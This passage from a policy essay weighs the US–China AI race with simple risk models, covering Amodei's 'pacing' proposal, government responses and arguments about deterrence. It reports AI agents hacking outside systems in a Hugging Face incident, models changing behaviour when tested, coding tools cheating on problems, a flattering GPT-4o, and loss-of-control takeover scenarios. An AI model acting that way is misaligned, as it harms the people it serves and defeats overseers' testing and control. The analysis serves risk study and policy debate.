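To use the break-even formula, a party needs at least two figures, the risk if it races and the risk if it stands aside. None of these estimates separates the two. Amodei now objects to such figures on similar grounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small".

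Dario Amodei is right that the risk depends on how people act, but that is a reason to give a separate estimate for each way of going ahead. Without those estimates, nobody can check his belief that Anthropic's participation makes the world safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

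Anthropic has also warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Companies list unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such an outcome is.

### The Hugging Face incident and the plan to slow down

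The accident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, some of the agents that carried out the cyberattacks sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. METR published an investigation in late August 2026. According to Basu, The New York Times reported a month later that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

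Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is commenting on a failure at OpenAI, a competitor, but he adds that less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

He published his proposal on September 12. The incident was one of his two reasons for it, and the other was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He proposed "pacing", which would not stop training but would give companies enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps:

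1. Each leading company admits outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

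Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from studying the models. Researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

This change in what researchers can learn could justify a slowdown even if the danger of racing had stayed the same. Suppose a company with an 80% chance of winning and an enmity of 0.5 faces a 20% risk of disaster in a race. The race is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A slowdown that preserved the company's lead would also be worth 0.72 if researchers learned nothing from the extra time. If the extra time cut the risk to 10%, the slowdown would be worth 0.81.

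The plan also includes measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes him as expecting such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

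### How Washington and Beijing replied

Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but Trump did not. The day after the essay appeared, he said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Superville and Tang. That claim is the second step of the argument for racing. Trump also thought the danger was exaggerated. Someone who holds both beliefs will probably want to race even if the rival holds back. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but warned against losing the American lead.

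David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the company heads that they set the pace of development themselves. If they didn't want to build superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree not to. The challenge is partly fair, because endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice, and any of these companies could have slowed down a little to show that it was serious. But a company that stops alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, and competitors that agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law. That risk is presumably one of the legal difficulties Amodei wanted the government to help with.

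Trump worried that slowing down would give up America's lead, but Chinese officials thought the plan was meant to extend it. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

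Chinese state media have their own reasons to attack export controls, but the complaint has some force. Suppose the Chinese government has an enmity of 0.5, thinks it has a 20% chance of winning a race, and is considering an agreement that carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the agreement leaves its chance of winning at 20%, the government should accept as long as it thinks the risk of disaster in a race is above 5%. If the terms cut its chance of winning to 5%, it should accept only if it thinks that risk is above about 17%.

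Export controls would not change this comparison if Washington meant to keep them whether or not China slowed down, because they would hurt China's chances just as much if it kept racing. But Washington would then give up its most obvious leverage, which is offering China chips in return for cooperating.

Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. The controls are meant to limit the damage if that happens. They would probably help the United States if negotiations failed, but they make failure more likely if China sees them as the plan's real purpose.

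### What they did next

The US and Chinese governments took some small steps together. After Xi visited Washington in late September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into what it meant. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent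 says* (2026).

These steps could reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, but they don't slow either country down. Trump opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen meeting, just after the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China.

At home, Trump chose voluntary commitments. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Basu notes that OpenAI announced products the same day that would make its AI more persistent and independent. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident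 safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says no security or safety incident prompted it.

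Anthropic's six-week delay may have little effect on when AI becomes dangerous. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and much of what the company learns can go into its next AI model. Anthropic may therefore lose six weeks of sales from a new product but very little technical progress.

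A second measure, delaying the use of new models in AI development, could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of such rules if they stayed in force the whole time AI was taking over AI research.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
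|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland considers generous. Even so, the estimates suggest that limiting how a company uses its models can slow progress more than delaying one large training run.

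A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to safety work. That could be a more convincing signal than the training delay, because it takes people away from the research that would keep Anthropic ahead.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks one or two extra years for safety research could make a big difference. But Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary.

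Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China kept going, the United States could use up a 12-month lead and still get only half of the two years he would like. To get the full two years, export controls would have to make the lead much longer, or China would have to slow down as well. His plan provides for both, but pursuing export controls makes it harder to get China to slow down.

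In January he agreed with Hassabis that he would favour a complete pause if every competitor joined, but in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, wouldn't apply if they paused too. His other reasons would still apply, because he thinks AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He seems to value a long pause much less than a slowdown, which may be why a 25% risk estimate did not lead him to call for a pause.

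The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China appeared determined to race regardless, the group thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. It therefore accepts part of the argument for racing, but only after a serious attempt at an agreement fails.

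### Whether the warning slowed the race

The Hugging Face incident is a small test of Tan's prediction that a limited disaster would not stop a race, and so far the prediction has held. Trump's main concern was still winning, OpenAI kept releasing more autonomous products, and the two governments agreed to nothing that limits the pace of development. But Anthropic did give up some time, although Tan's model implies that a company in a close race would not give up any unless its rivals did.

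It is hard to tell how much the incident had to do with this. Amodei cited it in his essay, but his second reason, faster progress, might have been enough to persuade him alone. The incident also did too little damage to show how governments would respond to a disaster that killed people. The clearest effect of the incident and faster progress together was that several company heads said publicly that they wanted a slowdown. That should have made each of them more confident that the others would reciprocate, but apparently not confident enough to slow down much.

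Different beliefs about the lead also mattered. Amodei thinks the United States can use some of its lead for safety, as long as it also extends that lead. Trump sees the same lead as a reason to keep going. In the formal models, a leader with a safe lead can be careful, but has no reason to be if it thinks there is little danger.

Xi's public position changed less, because Chinese leaders had been calling for human control of AI before the incident. In January 2025 the vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, told the World Economic Forum that a driver needs to know the brakes work before stepping on the accelerator. Both have expressed concern about the danger, but neither has offered to slow Chinese development.

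Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who previously worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that describing AI as a technology that will decide the future of civilisation raises companies' valuations and makes them seem strategically vital. In the United States, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic, according to People's Daily Online. These suspicions could explain the September essay better than the November delay, because a company trying to attract investors might talk about danger but would have less reason to postpone its next model.

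### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Much of the American case against slowing down depends on the belief that China is racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of two superpowers racing for a decisive advantage comes largely from American companies, commentators and officials, and that there is little public evidence that the Chinese government is trying to win such a race. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement a year later.

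The "AI Plus" plan, which the Chinese government published in August 2025, gives this view some support. It focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for more than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents in key areas by 2030, but sets no date for building AGI. If the government expected whoever built superintelligence first to win everything, it would probably have made building it the centre of the plan.

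Several Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and the eventual aim was superintelligence. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are usually less than a year behind American ones. If the Chinese government decided to enter a race, these companies could give it a strong position. American companies were also competing before Washington took much interest.

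Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, keeps working on AI that he expects to replace him. He writes the low-level programs that run AI efficiently on chips, and thinks AI may do this as well as he does within a year. He reasons that if he slowed down, other companies would continue and his career would end the same way, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). This is the fourth step of the argument for racing, that the rival won't stop, though he applies it to his job rather than to China's fate.

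Liu Shengyu also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He therefore has some enmity towards them, but his solution is to make the best AI cheap and available to everyone. That is nearly the opposite of seeking a decisive strategic advantage, because a country can't get one from a system that anyone can download. But a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its models away, and might stop if it took the lead.

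The lack of a visible Chinese race is also ambiguous because American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy. A government that wanted to race but couldn't get the chips might behave much like one that didn't want to race. It might concentrate on using AI throughout the economy while its own chip industry caught up. The evidence therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim about what China is doing now better than it supports any prediction of what China would do with more chips.

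The American government could cause a race by wrongly believing that China had already started one. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of disaster, a government that prefers a mutual pause will keep to it only if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly building is below 33%. If the American government put that chance at 40%, it would race even if China were holding back. China would then have a reason to race too, which would seem to confirm the Americans' suspicion.

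Vice-President JD Vance showed how this could happen in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause and Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Chinese officials can make the same mistake about the United States. Stan observes that China's commerce ministry treated Amodei's personal essay as White House policy, although Trump had rejected the essay's main proposal the day before.

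The pause that the AI Futures Project recommends would be one way to find out what China wants. If the United States visibly stopped and China kept building at full speed, it would be much harder to argue that the United States had invented the race. But even a three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of a 6-to-12-month lead.

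## Whether the winner would control its AI and keep its lead

A pause uses up a country's lead, but racing can waste it too. The winner might lose control of its AI, or a rival might steal the AI or attack the project before the winner benefits. Some critics therefore think the argument for racing is self-defeating, because racing makes the winner less likely to keep what it has won.

### Being first and staying in charge

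A party that claims an 80% chance of winning may mean only that it has an 80% chance of finishing first. To win, it must also stay in control of the AI it has built. If it has a 50% chance of staying in control after finishing first, its chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

This can reverse the decision to race. Suppose the rival would also have a 50% chance of losing control if it finished first. Racing then gives a 40% chance of victory, a 10% chance that the rival wins safely and a 50% chance of disaster. For a party with an enmity of 0.5, racing is worth 0.45, while letting the rival build alone at a 5% risk is worth 0.475, so even a strong favourite should stand aside.

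The break-even formula has separate terms for the chance of finishing first and the risk of disaster. It is a mistake to assume that moving faster raises the chance of finishing first but leaves the risk of disaster unchanged.

### What speed does to safety research

The risk would rise because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, faster development leaves less time for safety research on each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, a generation that would have been the most advanced for a year is the most advanced for only six months, and the shortfall in safety research grows with every generation. To make up the shortfall, a developer would need twice as many safety researchers, or researchers who were twice as productive, while competition was drawing people and chips into making AI more capable.

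Tan's assumption that safety research cuts the risk by the same proportion in each equal period gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If two years of research would cut the risk from 100% to 20%, one year would cut it only to about 45%. Suppose a developer doubles its speed, raising its chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%, while its rival keeps its old pace and 20% risk. The developer's chance of a safe victory rises only from 40% to 44%, and the overall risk of disaster doubles from 20% to 40%. The extra speed is worthwhile only if the developer's enmity is above about 0.82. If speed had no effect on the risk, it would be worthwhile at any enmity above zero.

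Racing also makes tests for dangerous AI less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer can safely handle AI up to a certain level of capability. Tests show how close its systems are to that level, but they prevent harm only if the developer can stop before crossing it. Suppose a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test detects nine dangerous systems out of ten. If the developer stops after every warning, the risk falls to 2%. If competition means it can stop after only half of them, the risk is 11%, and if it can never stop, the risk stays at 20%. A warning could still help by persuading a rival or a government to slow down. However, Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour as a result.

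The time for safety research would shrink most once AI did most AI research. Suppose AI made capabilities research ten times as fast, so that each generation of AI took five weeks to develop instead of a year. If AI sped up safety research just as much, researchers could do as much safety work per generation as before. But if a quarter of the safety work depended on human judgement or slow experiments, and AI sped up only the rest, a year of safety work would take 3.9 months. The next generation would arrive before researchers were a third of the way through. Capabilities research has bottlenecks too, such as long training runs, so the real imbalance might be smaller.

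Technical research would not deal with every danger, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean something about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Whoever controls the AI misuses it.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting it.
- A series of smaller shocks brings society down.
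- Competition leads people to hand over power to AI little by little.

Successful alignment would prevent only the takeover. Preventing the other four also calls for laws, treaties and stronger institutions. AI might help people negotiate these, but a legislature cannot deliberate twice as fast just because AI advances twice as fast. Any of the five could also happen long after the first AGI, so a winner that avoided them at first would have to keep doing so.

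### Whether safety research needs faster progress

One reply is that safety research needs more advanced systems. If half of the progress on safety came from having better systems, regardless of how much time researchers had with them, doubling the speed in the earlier example would raise the risk from 20% to 30% instead of 45%.

The reply is strongest when existing systems are too weak to show the behaviour that researchers need to study. A developer then has a reason to build systems capable enough to show it, but should stay at that level long enough to learn from them and also has to use them for safety work. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human, then use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had broken a promise to devote 20% of its computing power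 to the project.

### Spending a lead on caution

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a country could combine speed with safety by using part of a long lead to make its AI safer. It might delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. He thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could easily be decisive for safety, because two months would leave no margin.

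But a developer that gains its lead by hurrying has already given up time for safety research. If it does two years' work in one and then waits a year, it has had two years for safety research, the same as if it had never hurried. Hurrying leaves it knowing more about safety only if it can learn more in the year of waiting, with a finished system to study, than it would have in the year it skipped. The table continues the earlier example, in which a developer that never hurried would face a 20% risk.

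| How much of a one-year lead the developer spends | Risk if research on the finished system is no more productive | Risk if it is twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Six months | 30% | 20% |
| All of it | 20% | 9% |

Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works best if the first reply is right and safety research is much more productive with advanced systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that limits the danger developers may create before a deadline. In the model, extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and the regulator has to write its rules before it knows how productive that research is. Safety research also makes every later system less dangerous, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the limit. A developer that saves its whole lead for the final stage may learn more per month, but it has less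 protection in the earlier stages.

A leader might pause out of self-interest, even if this lets its rival catch up. In one equilibrium of the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the leading firm races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. The follower always races. But nobody wins outright in this model, and a government that expected to lose everything if its rival caught up would be less willing to pause.

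The lead also has to last longer than the slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. That would cover Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, but not the much longer slowdown that some forecasters think necessary.

### Whether leaders have spent their leads

AI companies have used little of their leads for safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reports in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that companies used to hold some finished models back for many months. By 2025, they typically described outside testing lasting a few days to a few weeks.

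Brundage accepts that the change came partly from companies becoming more practised at safety work. But if that explained all of it, they should also have been fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and AI coding tools from Anthropic and others cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also wrote in their safety policies that they might each relax their safeguards if others did.

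Companies may even respond to progress on safety by speeding up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing laboratories. When safety research becomes more productive in the model, the risk falls, but the laboratories then race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain. Safety research is still well worth doing in the model because most of the benefit remains.

Anthropic's six-week training delay in November 2026 is a small example of a company giving up time. None of this evidence directly tests Aschenbrenner's plan, because the companies had short leads over one another and he wants a national lead of years. It does suggest that leaders rarely use a short lead for caution. A government with a long lead might act differently, though the United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union.

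### When a less careful rival would do worse

Another reply is that a less careful rival would do worse. This holds only if the rival's AI would be more dangerous than the one the careful developer builds in a hurry. In the earlier example, hurrying gave a careful developer a 45% risk of disaster. The world would be safer with a careless rival in front if that rival, working at its own pace, would run a 30% risk, but not if it would run a 60% risk.

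The careful developer also has to stop its rival from stealing its system. Situational Awareness warns that China could steal an AI able to do AI research, use it with less caution, and reach superintelligence first. The careful developer's speed would then only have hastened the outcome it most wanted to prevent. A country that races to keep AI out of careless hands therefore needs good security before it tries to go faster.

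### Three dangers that follow from the premises

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that motivate a race also imply that it would be extremely dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would let its owner overpower any army and that governments know this. They describe three dangers: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the concentration of power at home.

A war could start because a country that was about to lose the race expected to lose its nuclear deterrent, and perhaps its independence. A limited attack on the leader's data centres and chip factories might seem less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid provoking China into this:

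1. China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then the United States would have no need to race it.
2. The United States might keep the project secret. But the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
3. China might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But it would expect that only in a close race, which would leave the United States no time for caution.

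The third point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety work is also long enough to frighten the rival.

The enmity that justifies racing can also justify an attack. Suppose a country expects to lose, but could even the odds by attacking its rival's project. If its enmity is 0.9, attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance of setting off a disastrous war is below about 82%. If its enmity is 0.1, that chance must be below about 5%. These figures assume that the attack works and that the AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. Anyone who thinks the United States should accept an extreme risk to avoid Chinese domination should expect China to do the same to avoid American domination.

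Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the premises were true. An AI that could defeat every army would threaten its own developer's survival if it escaped. It would also probably have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead of other countries' armies and AI systems, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Their claim about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about probability is weaker because a leader might pull away gradually if its rivals failed to catch up or intervene.

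Whoever controlled the AI, perhaps a company, the head of the project or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup easier, so winning the race could end the democracy that Americans were trying to protect. Few outsiders could keep the project in check if it were carried out quickly and in secret.

This danger makes winning less valuable. Suppose an American victory carried a one-in-four chance of a dictatorship as bad as Chinese rule. With an enmity of 0.5, victory would be worth 0.875 instead of 1. A country with an 80% chance of winning would then accept a risk of at most 41%, down from 47%.

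To get what it raced for, a government has to finish first and then get past all three dangers. If it has an 80% chance of success at each of these four steps, its overall chance is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The premises make all three dangers plausible, but they don't establish these numbers. A government that trusted its defences, its engineers and its constitution enough could accept every premise and still choose to race.

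### Whether a small lead would be decisive

All three dangers are smaller if finishing first matters less than racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a scale on which each generation of AI is one level above the last. AI at level 30 might give its owner a decisive advantage over a country at level 15, but not over one at level 29. The winner would need a very long lead to gain a decisive advantage, and rivals have several ways to prevent one.

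The leader could lose a lead of several generations at once if a rival stole its latest system and knew how to run it. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where level 5 would stop a determined attack by a major state. Moving up to level 4 or 5 would take much longer than a few months.

Rivals can also imitate the leader without breaking in, by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method known as distillation. They can also let the leader pay to discover what works, which is cheaper than leading if each new advance costs more than the last. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might deliberately choose this approach, letting the Americans get to AGI first and then trying to make better use of it.

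James Fearon, a political scientist who studied why rational leaders fight wars, argues in the same collection that even a long lead in software might take years to become a lead in weapons. An AI could design an excellent drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, train the soldiers and settle thousands of arguments about how to do it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, which would hold back automated factories.

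### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon also doubts that AI could overcome nuclear weapons, which it would have to do to give anyone a fully decisive advantage. An attacker would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or intercept every one in flight.

A disarming strike would be difficult even with very accurate weapons and sensors. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear launchers hidden at sea, in forests and underground. If the attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 90%, which still leaves the attacker with nearly a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate. The defender could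 make the strike harder still by adding decoys.

These figures assume that the launchers survive or fail independently. But a cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable them all at once. Aschenbrenner imagines superhuman hacking that shuts down whole armies. Fearon replies that countries can isolate their command systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

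Missile defence has a different weakness, because nuclear weapons don't have to travel by missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross long distances by itself, apparently partly out of worry about American missile defences. A desperate country could also smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon points out that governments have never managed to stop drug smuggling.

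If Fearon is right, the winner of an AI race could get only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker one, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion, and would still do so if an opponent had a superintelligent economy.

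Rendall and colleagues argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive. But it doesn't support racing, because if we can't predict what superintelligence could do, we can't be confident that it would bring victory.

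Fearon's argument is most convincing if countries have time to respond. They can move submarines, build decoys and isolate their command systems, but not in a few weeks. He also says he has no considered view on the danger of AI acting on its own, so his argument doesn't rule out a disaster in which nobody wins.

### Sabotage and preventive attack

A country that was falling behind might act against the leader before knowing whether Fearon was right. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. The attacker would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

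The winner could also lose its lead if rivals deterred each other by threatening to attack AI projects, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a balance would last. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets. If defences against hacking and sabotage improved, bombing might be the only threat left. Each side would also have to understand that the other was prepared to attack, and one government or commander who didn't could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether the risk of nuclear escalation would be higher under this kind of deterrence or in a race.

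Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a preventive war might not happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence of what governments would do, because the players' decisions put no one in real danger.

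Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than what it can do. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that a government might attack because it thought its rival was close to a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon was possible. To prevent this, he says, a country can protect its AI industry so that attacks would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival by being open or sharing technology. Threats work badly against cyberattacks and sabotage, because the victim may not know who was responsible.

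In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a full strategy of protection in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to knock out and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A country that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to race or attack. The strategy is much less useful against an AI that has escaped human control, which could endanger even a country well protected from its rivals.

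Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that a faster race could reduce the danger of war. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments are likely to misjudge one another, and that rapid, open progress would shorten it. But she assumes that governments can see roughly how capable one another's systems are and how much computing power they use. A race gives them strong reasons to hide both, so her argument supports openness more than it supports speed.

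### If being first is not decisive

Supporters of racing have two replies to these doubts. The stronger one is that self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one. If a developer six months ahead got AI that made its research ten times as fast, it could do five years' worth of work before its rival reached the same point. That might be enough to win even if no single generation of AI was decisive.

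Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that the same speed would make it harder for anyone to keep control of the AI, and a country has no decisive advantage if it has lost control of its AI. An intelligence explosion could therefore increase the benefit of finishing first while reducing the winner's chance of survival. The argument for a decisive lead also fails if a rival steals the self-improving system early on, or if each improvement turns out to be harder than the last.

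The other reply is that even a modest advantage may matter. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will favour defenders overall. Such an advantage could be worth a lot of money and effort, but it doesn't justify extreme risks, because losing it would be much less bad than a disaster.

Critics of racing can't argue at full strength both that the winner would gain little and that a rival would start a war to stop it from winning. The more decisive finishing first is, the more there is to win and the more reason a rival has to attack. The danger of losing control of the AI depends less on how decisive finishing first is, because haste leaves less time for safety research either way.

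The most dangerous situation is one in which both governments believe that finishing first would be decisive when it would not. They would take all the risks of a race, including war, for an advantage that neither could get. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, persuading Washington and Beijing of it would make a race less likely. But if he is wrong, a government that accepted his argument could be left defenceless, so neither is likely to rely on it without also strengthening its own deterrent.
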